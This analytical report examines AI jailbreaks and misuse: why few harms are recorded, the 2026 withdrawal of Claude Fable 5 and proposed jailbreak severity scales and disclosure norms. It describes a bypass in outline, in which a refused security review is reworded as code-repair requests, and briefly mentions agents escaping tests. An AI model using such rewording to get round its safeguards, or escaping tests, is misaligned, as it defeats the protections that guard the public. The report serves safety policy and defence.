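Independent collections have a similar problem. The Russian researchers reviewed 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks, but these include legal searches for software flaws and cases where agents escaped from tests with no human attacker involved. Investigators also find mostly the kinds of misuse they look for. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, argues that AI companies concentrate on cyberattacks, rogue AI, and biological, chemical and similar weapons, while neglecting the ways terrorists already use their models.

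### Three explanations for a short list of harms

For models that people can jailbreak so often, the list of confirmed serious harms is fairly short. The safeguards may be stopping most attackers, attackers may rarely need to break them, or investigators may be missing most of the harm. With invented numbers, all three can produce the same record:

| Explanation | Attempts to break safeguards | Attempts that lead to harm | Share found and published | Recorded cases |
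|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work | 10,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Attackers rarely need to break them | 200 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Detection is poor | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

In its September report, Anthropic found only one case of malicious activity on Claude Fable 5 and its Mythos models, which have its strongest safeguards. The case was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their answers. The safeguards may have worked, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months of the period the report covered, and attackers were doing well enough with older models. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

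There is some evidence for each explanation. In favour of the safeguards, a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave only limited help. The motorcycle question and the service that sent refused requests to a competitor's model support the second explanation.

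Poor detection is probably also part of the answer, because outsiders first reported several of the best-documented cases. Gambit reported the Mexican breach, TrendAI found bandcampro's logs, Pham found the DeepSeek server, and Juelich learned about Boko Haram by talking to former members. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links banned ChatGPT accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because the users themselves had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

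Better data could help separate these explanations. Developers could publish the number of blocked attempts, counted by person where possible, not by account. Many blocked attempts and few harms would suggest that safeguards are preventing harm, provided that detection is good. A developer could test its detection by hiring people to run realistic fake campaigns without telling its monitoring team, then publishing the share that the team caught. Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins could record whether the attacker used AI, which model, and whether it refused any requests. Because their cases start with a victim, they would include attacks made with open-weight models, whose use developers cannot monitor.

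Two independent lists of campaigns would also allow a rough estimate of how many went unnoticed. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If developers list $n_1$ campaigns, outside investigators list $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With 100 campaigns on the first list, 20 on the second and 5 on both, the estimated total is 400, although the two lists together contain only 115. The true total would probably be higher, because conspicuous campaigns are more likely to appear on both lists. To make such an estimate, the lists would also have to cover the same services and period, and developers would have to share cases they now keep private.

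### Public jailbreaks and later misuse

Neither these threat reports nor Juelich's study tests whether models with more, or more severe, public jailbreaks are later misused more. Trim's tutorial is one documented case of a public post leading to a criminal product, and Open Measures describes the market around such products, but neither shows how often public jailbreaks lead to them.

Comparing models would mislead, because a popular and capable model attracts both more hobbyists who post jailbreaks and more criminals. The two counts would rise together even if no criminal ever read a post. Tracking individual jailbreaks would be more informative. A developer could search its logs for a method before and after its publication, and check how many of the method's new users went on to attempt something harmful. If publication mostly attracts curious people who try the prompt once and leave,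 the number of public jailbreaks will be a poor measure of misuse, but even one post could add substantially to misuse if it attracts people like Trim's customers.

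## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the attempt to rate severity

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of its safeguards. Nobody had reported any harm from the finding. Anthropic then withdrew the model from all users for nearly three weeks. People who had read the Amazon report disagreed about how serious the finding was and whether it was a jailbreak at all. Anthropic and later the Frontier Model Forum responded with scales for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

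### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had considered its Mythos model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a handful of organisations use it. The public release therefore depended heavily on new safeguards. Anthropic says it moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. It also says that its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

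Within a day, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic disputed the claim. The government acted on the separate finding at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next two days, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share its report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether they had their own evidence or whether any compete with Anthropic.

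Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic received the formal directive at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The directive imposed export controls. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes them as an escalation in how the United States restricts foreign nationals' access to AI. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) explains that giving a controlled technology to a noncitizen counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The directive therefore covered foreign customers everywhere and Anthropic's foreign employees.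 Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Export controls are an odd remedy for a jailbreak. The directive would have let American users, including criminals, keep using Fable 5 with the flaw unfixed. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with. A way around Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence of the risk from Mythos 5. Officials were probably worried about who could use the underlying model as well as about the technique in the report.

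The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Social media claims that Anthropic withdrew the model again on 2 July are unconfirmed, and Anthropic's own notices are evidence against them. A company post, which SecurityBrief UK covered on 3 July, described Fable 5 as available to all users worldwide. On 5 August, Anthropic's launch page still listed only one suspension, followed by the return of both models. By Anthropic's count, the model had reached hundreds of millions of people, so a second withdrawal would have been hard to miss.

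### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, formerly worked on security at Microsoft and has held two government advisory roles. Anthropic asked her to review the Amazon report, and she wrote about it on her blog. According to Kahn, the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security problems but wrote patches when they asked it to repair the code. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches.

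A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use repair requests to learn where a program is weak. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

To find out how this would help an attacker, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. The models that identified the same vulnerabilities included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Eight models reproduced the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5. Kimi's result matters most because people can download that model, and no government can withdraw the copies.

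The passage Willison (2026) quotes from Moussouris's post also makes the finding look less serious. The Amazon researchers gave their requests to Mythos and Opus as well, and Moussouris mentions a refusal there only from Fable 5. If Opus did review the code when asked directly, the rewording only got Fable 5 to do what an older model already did.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the particular outputs in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about how far the technique could go. Much weaker models could do the same tasks, so the results don't show whether a request for repairs could unlock abilities that only Mythos has. Finding out would require trying the technique on code with flaws that other models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

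### The case for the government's reaction

Officials had some reason to worry about harder code. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If a simple change of wording gets past those safeguards on easy code, it might also do so on harder code, where the model's extra ability matters.

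An administration official told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they don't surpass the bar that Mythos set. Anthropic was judging the answers that the jailbreak produced, but someone who judges the model itself, as the official did, would not find it very reassuring that Haiku 4.5 can handle Amazon's examples.

The best reply is that Anthropic expected some failures like this one. The company says Amazon's technique worked only on requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless, and that it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Such a breach is likely whether the protection against serious attacks is strong or weak, so it is only weak evidence about that protection. Kahn also notes that the technique didn't unlock Mythos's most worrying ability, finding several vulnerabilities and combining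 them into an attack without human help. Later in the summer, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 either.

Amazon's involvement is some reason to take the worry seriously. As a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little financial incentive to damage the company's newest product, so its concern was probably sincere, though it could still have been mistaken. Amazon told Axios that governments often ask it about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions. Kahn could not establish why Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 or when they first told Anthropic.

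Anthropic's response may have influenced the government's decision as much as the technique did. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and dismissed the finding as isolated. The source thought the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic officials told the government that the jailbreak was relatively simple, that other models could do the same and that it didn't reveal a flaw in Fable's safety systems.

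Politics may also have played a part, though that doesn't affect whether Moussouris was right about the code. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic's choice of her as a reviewer had inflamed tensions because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat".

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June and had to work out for itself which report had prompted the directive. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials had evidence beyond the Amazon report. A government may have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, but doing so makes its decision very hard to assess.

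### Whether a defensive request can be a jailbreak

Moussouris argued that the finding was not even a minor bypass of the safeguards, because programmers need models to repair bugs, explain why the repairs matter and write tests for them. She thought no one could meaningfully fix the supposed vulnerability, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders.

Her description of the requests seems right, but the Amazon researchers did find a jailbreak. Fable 5 had refused to review the code for security problems, and rewording the request got it to reveal much the same information. That fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, which depends on what the safeguards were meant to prevent, not on whether the result is dangerous. As far as anyone has shown, this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

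The list of permitted and forbidden uses that Anthropic published in July shows why people could disagree. It sorts requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
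| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Amazon asked for repairs, which are benign on this list. The answers revealed flaws that other models could find, which is low-risk dual use. The one demonstration of an exploit looks more like high-risk dual use, although weaker models could produce it too. A classifier for requests and a classifier for answers could reasonably label the same exchange differently.

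About 100 cybersecurity professionals from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe signed an open letter against the export controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that the controls took a valuable tool away from defenders while China's models were improving. They also wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

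The letter is useful evidence that many professionals outside Anthropic thought the response excessive. It is weaker evidence about what the Amazon researchers found, because most signatories had presumably not read the report. The signatories' claim that Mythos-class models aren't uniquely good also conflicts with what Anthropic says about Mythos 5. If Anthropic is right, their argument holds for Amazon's examples but not for everything the model can do.

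In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor at most, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

### Who had a stake, and what CAISI confirmed

Anthropic had strong reasons to call the finding minor. Its most capable public model was off the market, its foreign employees could not use the model, and Anthropic had told customers that the safeguards were stronger than any before. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic or from Moussouris, whom the company asked for a review. Still, Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the comparison with other models, so a false claim would have been risky.

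The most relevant independent check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view concerns the safeguards as a whole and doesn't confirm that the Amazon technique was harmless.

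The end of the export controls doesn't settle that question either. Besides improving its safeguards, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Officials may have lifted the controls because they no longer saw a danger, were satisfied with the new classifier, or had gained more oversight.

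The same administration official told Axios that companies would have to bring any model at or above the level of Mythos to the government before release. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Techzine reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in stages, seemingly because of what had happened to Fable 5.

Anthropic had warned on 12 June that if one narrow jailbreak were generally treated as grounds for recalling a model, almost all new releases would stop. This seems correct, because the AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tested. A government that wants to withdraw dangerous models but allow others needs a standard that separates serious jailbreaks from trivial ones.

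### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic, with the government's involvement, trained a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

If each attempt independently had exactly a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic's monitoring should easily detect that many blocked requests from one account. But the 1% figure applies to the reported technique, and an attacker could look for another wording.

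The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Even a small increase could affect a lot of people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users ask for a million code repairs a day and 100 of the requests come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the rest would stop 99 bad requests and about 10,000 good ones. Moussouris was right that blocking the technique would make the model less useful for defence, though she was wrong if she meant that nobody could block it.

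The patch seems to have very little benefit for Amazon's examples. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the user still gets the information unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The patch could prevent harm mainly where Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 can't. It therefore makes the most sense as a precaution in case the technique works on harder code, which Anthropic's comparison didn't rule out.

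### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments need a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version at the start of July, along with a new programme for reporting jailbreaks. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level above zero to be several times more serious than the one below.

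The level depends on scores on four axes:

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth: how many tasks or targets it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
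| Ease of weaponisation: how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is public, or very easy to find |

The capability axis is about skill in hacking, and the ease axis is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak could give a hacker expert-level help and still be very hard to reproduce. A jailbreak also scores lower on the capability axis if it produces many false leads and only an expert can tell which leads are real, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

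The scorer adds up the four scores to get an initial level. Adding may seem strange for a scale on which each level is several times worse than the last, but it makes sense if the scores behave like logarithms. Suppose that severity *S* is the product of the gain *G*, the breadth *B*, the ease *E* and the discoverability *D*. Then

$$\log S=\log G+\log B+\log E+\log D$$

so adding one point to any score multiplies the severity by a fixed amount. Anthropic doesn't give this formula, and it calls its scale logarithmic only in spirit.

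The sum would badly overrate a jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do, because the jailbreak could still score points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if the capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Adding the scores can also hide large differences between jailbreaks. In an invented example, a jailbreak that gives experts a dangerous new ability but works on only one vulnerability might score 4 for gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability. A mildly useful jailbreak that works more widely might score 1, 2, 1 and 1. Both total 5, so they would start at the same severity level.

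Anthropic treats the initial level as a floor, which scorers may raise if the scores understate the danger. They might do so if the jailbreak revealed a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with other known ones. This rule makes it harder for a developer to play down a finding after scoring. A developer that wants a low rating would have to argue for low scores on the axes, especially a zero on capability gain.

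On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding scores zero for capability gain. That would make it CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale, even though it led to hundreds of millions of people losing access to a model. If a scorer gave it a 1 instead, perhaps because the technique might work on harder code, the other axes would count too. Ease and discoverability would probably both score high, because the request was simple and is now famous. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the finding up by more than one level. Capability gain was the main technical point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed in June.

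Anthropic drew up the scale after the dispute and had an obvious interest in one that would rate such findings as harmless. The rule about capability gain therefore deserves a careful look, but it is sound, because how much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker could use.

### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that a vast number of programs used. The flaw, made public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

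If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and the model had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, capability gain would be high, because the attacker would have learned of an undefended way into a great many systems. Breadth would be zero if the technique worked only on this flaw. A scorer could still raise the final level, because Anthropic allows that for critical, hard-to-find flaws like Log4Shell.

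If someone jailbroke a model today and got the same answer, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Every security scanner can detect Log4Shell and anyone can read about it, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops there. The answer would be no more useful than a web search, even if it matched word for word the earlier answer that would have been a serious danger.

A severity rating therefore needs a date, and someone has to revise it when other tools improve.

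The example also shows a risk in testing with old flaws. Suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today by reasoning through the code, without having read about it. The flaw is no use to an attacker, but a model that can do this might also find a similar flaw that nobody has patched. Someone who scored only the answer would give the jailbreak a zero and miss that ability. The Amazon report has the same weakness, since its researchers worked with known vulnerabilities. To score capability gain properly, testers would need flaws that are not yet public, or at least ones that the model can't have seen in training.

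### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published version 1.0 of its own severity framework. Tom's Hardware compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating how severe a software vulnerability is. The Forum's framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. They include capability gain, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. The Forum invited comments until 21 December.

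The two scales are similar in most respects, but the Forum gives capability gain more influence. In Anthropic's draft, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring, while a gain of one counts like a point on any other axis. In the Forum's version, capability gain limits the other components, so a jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly shouldn't get a high rating just because it is broad and easy to use.

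This makes a false alarm over a case like Amazon's less likely, but it also makes the rating depend even more on capability gain, the hardest component to measure. Anyone can check whether a technique is public or whether it works on the first try. To measure capability gain, testers need to know what attackers can do with every other tool they have, and the laboratory trials of novices show how much work that takes even for a few tasks. Underestimating the gain would lower the whole rating.

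### Who gives the scores

Anthropic's draft sets out how to score a jailbreak but doesn't specify who should do it. If developers score jailbreaks of their own models, they have an interest in low ratings. They could, for instance, lower a rating by comparing the jailbreak with a tool that very few attackers use. Competitors and researchers who want recognition for a discovery have an interest in high ratings.

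This conflict already exists. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write in AI Frontiers that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe they are, and decide alone when to update their safeguards. FAR.AI tests models for many of these developers before release, so a researcher with fewer connections would probably have even less influence.

A common scale could at least make such disputes more precise. In June, the government described a national security threat, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding. With a scale, the government might have had to state what capability gain it saw, and Anthropic could have answered with tests on other models. They might still have disagreed, because the scale doesn't specify which comparisons are fair or how to rate a technique that might work on harder tasks.

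Before anyone relies on the ratings, a developer, a government institute and an outside researcher could each rate the same 30 or so jailbreaks, without seeing the others' scores, to check whether they agree. Their scores would probably differ a lot. Franco's five AI judges disagreed widely about which answers were harmful, and judging harm is arguably easier than judging what an answer adds to an expert's other tools.

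A jailbreak scores zero on the discoverability axis while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and gets the full score if the reporter publishes it. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but if developers address the highest-rated jailbreaks first, a researcher who stays quiet could wait longer for a fix than one who posts the method online.

### Harms other than hacking

Both scales cover only cybersecurity. Kumari says the Forum's framework is meant to measure attempts to get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the C in CJS stands for cyber. So neither scale can rate a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, the misuse developers guard against most heavily.

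Adapting the four axes to biology would require changing more than the examples. A hacker can often test an attack within minutes and try again if it fails. A biological weapon also takes laboratory work, so a jailbreak that works on the first try may still be a long way from an attack. Software companies can also patch flaws that a jailbreak has exposed, which isn't possible for weaknesses in the human immune system.

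The scales also leave out much of the recorded misuse. Anthropic's July post excludes fraud and scams from the scope of its cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or other hacking. The fake dating profiles in Anthropic's September report would probably get no rating.

*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes another scoring system, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from the AI security group 0DIN. It covers illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. For each subject, it scores an answer from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains, then combines the scores into an overall rating from 0 to 10.

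| Scale | Harms covered | How much depends on what attackers can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft CJS | Cyber | Zero gain ends the scoring |
| Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | Cyber | Gain limits the other three components |
| 0DIN's framework | Drugs, chemical and biological threats, copyright and others | The content scores measure what the answer contains, not what it adds |

A score for content is easier to automate, because no one has to study other tools. But an answer copied from a public textbook could score as high as a real discovery. A model that finds Log4Shell would score about the same today as in 2021.

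### Whether the scores predict anything

Anthropic's draft doesn't describe any check of its scores against later events, and the Forum's version is too new for anyone to have checked its scores this way. Until someone does, a rating is an organised expert opinion. It can help people decide which findings to deal with first, but it doesn't show that a CJS-3 jailbreak leads to more harm than a CJS-2.

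Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of rating software flaws. Security teams use separate systems to rate how severe a flaw is (CVSS), estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it in the near future (EPSS), and help decide how to respond (SSVC). Anthropic's scale combines the first two, since capability gain and breadth are mostly about severity, while ease and discoverability are mostly about likelihood. Anthropic also plans to use the result to decide how fast to respond.

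Keeping likelihood separate would make it easier to test. A developer could estimate the chance that attackers will use each newly reported jailbreak within a month, then search its logs for attempts. If attackers used about a third of the jailbreaks it had given a 30% chance, its estimates would be good. Severity takes much longer to check, because confirmed cases of serious harm are rare and investigators seldom know which jailbreak the attacker used.

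Anthropic's claim that each level is several times more serious than the last is testable in principle. If "several" means four, CJS-4 jailbreaks should cause on average 64 times as much harm as CJS-1 jailbreaks. But developers will hurry to fix the jailbreaks they rate as critical, and Anthropic plans to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe class. Critical jailbreaks could therefore end up with less recorded harm than minor ones that stayed open for months. Researchers would have to allow for how long each jailbreak remained usable, for example by comparing harm per day before the fix.

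## Whether and how to publish a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it, report it to the developer, or tell nobody. People who find flaws in ordinary software often practice coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay, known as an embargo. Researchers and companies argued for years before settling on this custom, and it may not suit jailbreaks. Whether it does depends largely on how well the developer can fix a jailbreak and how soon somebody else would have found it.

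### What publication does for defenders and attackers

A developer that expects a jailbreak to become public has a strong reason to fix it first. Without that pressure, the developer may not act on a report. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety research organisation MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI. He included redacted evidence that it had elicited step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. In an AI Frontiers essay with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, he says he received only an automated reply.

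Publishing a jailbreak also lets outsiders check developers' claims. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 and that Anthropic denied it. Readers who couldn't see the prompts and answers had to decide whom to believe. Lawmakers and users have the same difficulty. Most people who wanted to judge the government's reaction to the Amazon report had only second-hand descriptions of the report.

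The main argument against publishing a jailbreak is that it lets people use a method they couldn't have found themselves. Trim published a tutorial on getting past Claude's safeguards, and less than three months later he was selling a hacking tool built on it. A method may also work on several companies' models, so publishing it after one developer has fixed the problem can still expose the others.

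Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to weigh these effects. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. Very skilled attackers can often find a method alone, and very unskilled ones can't apply it, so publication most helps those in between, in a "Goldilocks zone" of skill. A ready-made prompt widens this zone to include anyone who can copy and paste, whereas a general description helps only people who can rebuild the attack.

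The width of the zone also depends on the crime. A novice who pastes in a prompt and gets working malware may be able to use it the same day, but one who gets a biology protocol still has to carry it out in a laboratory, which most participants in the 2025 trial failed to do.

To judge how much publication would help defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution would be to spread. They reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasoned that way, everything would be published. They think a researcher should instead ask what decision the whole field ought to make.

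They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were writing after OpenAI had held back GPT-2, and their main examples were machine-written text and faked voices. Criminals had used a faked voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit no company can patch. A jailbreak exploits a system that a developer controls, so this part of their argument applies much less to jailbreaks.

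### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

| | Typical software flaw | Jailbreak of a model on a company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | The software's maker | Each developer whose model is vulnerable |
| How complete the fix is | Often complete | Usually partial, and it may block harmless requests |
| How the fix reaches users | Many users have to install an update | It takes effect for everyone at once |
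| How an outsider checks the fix | Run the old attack on the new version | Repeat the attack many times, and try variants |

Some software flaws also have to be fixed by many organizations. Log4Shell was one, but they could all base their repairs on a single correction to the shared logging code. When the same jailbreak works on four developers' models, there is no shared code to correct, so each developer has to adjust its own model or classifiers.

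Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks and that the patch fully resolves it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic also had a new classifier ready within weeks, but it left a small share of attempts unblocked and flagged harmless coding requests more often. In a footnote to its announcement, Anthropic concedes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A partial fix weakens the case for publishing a jailbreak afterwards, since a reader who learns the method can look for a variant that still works.

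Checking a fix is harder too. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts that all fail. A tester who sends 300 requests for help with a weapon will probably lose their account, unless the developer has agreed to the test. They would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed its filters.

In one respect, jailbreaks of hosted models are safer to publish than flaws in installed software. A software patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, and Anthropic notes that attackers sometimes build their tools by studying patches. They can then attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. An update to a classifier on a company's own servers reveals far less and applies to every user at once. Publication is also less necessary for hosted models. Software makers have to announce a flaw partly so that users will install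 the update, but chatbot users have nothing to install.

For biology and chemistry, the most important difference between jailbreaks and software flaws is that a jailbreak report can contain two dangerous things, the method and the answer it produced. A fix can make the method useless, just as a patch stops an attack on a software flaw on any machine that has it, but a correct weapon recipe still works after the fix. This is a good reason to keep some answers secret permanently, but not a reason to keep the method secret for as long.

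None of this applies well to open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can remove its refusals altogether, so a published jailbreak gives them little that they couldn't already get. This weakens the argument for secrecy, which would normally be strong because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

### How soon somebody else would find it

Keeping a method secret protects almost nobody if attackers are about to find it anyway. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated how often this happens with software by searching records of more than 2,600 flaws for those that two independent parties had reported. They concluded that 12.7% of the flaws had been found more than once, with rates from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 9%. In a well-known case, the Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed in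 widely used encryption software for about two years, and then two groups found it within days of each other.

Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that the paper's first version, which gave higher rates, contained mistakes. For instance, Google's testing software had automatically created some of the apparent duplicates in Chrome. The figures above are the corrected ones.

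A study from the research organisation RAND points the other way. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the secret flaws in RAND's collection lasted 6.9 years on average, and the risk of exposure in the first 90 days was under 1%. The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to the makers, which may be easier to find than those RAND studied. Ablon's talk on the RAND research, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, defines a collision as a flaw that someone else discovers and discloses. That definition excludes cases where an intelligence agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which are the kind that critics of secrecy worry about.

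AI has probably made all these figures out of date for some software. Linux kernel maintainer wtarreau (2026) says in *Significant raise of reports* that the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct. The list also receives duplicates daily, which had never happened before. Another kernel developer, greg k-h (2026), says that different groups report the same bug within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, has also seen several groups use language models to find the same flaw during an embargo.

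Some maintainers have concluded that a flaw found with a language model is effectively public. The Linux kernel's new documentation requires people to report AI-found bugs openly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. However, Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a critic who calls public reporting absurd because it helps attackers and takes away the maintainers' control over their own schedule. But private reporting has problems too. Stanley (2026), who handles reports for several large projects under a maximum embargo of 90 days, describes their processes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* as "bursting at the seams".

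Nobody seems to have measured how often people independently find the same jailbreak. Linux may be a poor guide, because anyone can run the same AI tool over the same public code without being noticed. Someone searching for a jailbreak of Claude has to send requests to Anthropic, which can block them and close the account. But many people start from the same published techniques. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 many times with random combinations of such techniques, so others will soon find any simple jailbreak of that model, if they haven't already. A jailbreak that took experts seven hours to find might stay secret much longer.

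### An example with invented rates

Suppose a malicious party has a probability *q* of finding a given jailbreak within a year, and that the risk is the same every day. The chance that they find it within *t* days is

$$1-(1-q)^{t/365}$$

If a private fix takes 30 days, the malicious party has about a 0.5% chance of finding the jailbreak before the fix when *q* is 6%, and about a 5.5% chance when *q* is 50%.

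This makes a month of secrecy look cheap, but the comparison also depends on what the developer does with the month. Suppose that a public post would force a fix within three days. Everyone would then have a working jailbreak for three days. With a private report, we can calculate the average number of days for which the malicious party has one:

| Yearly chance of discovery | Found within 30 days | Average days of exposure if the fix takes 30 days | Average days of exposure if there is no fix for a year |
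|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 11 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 102 |
| 99% | 31.5% | 5.0 | 287 |

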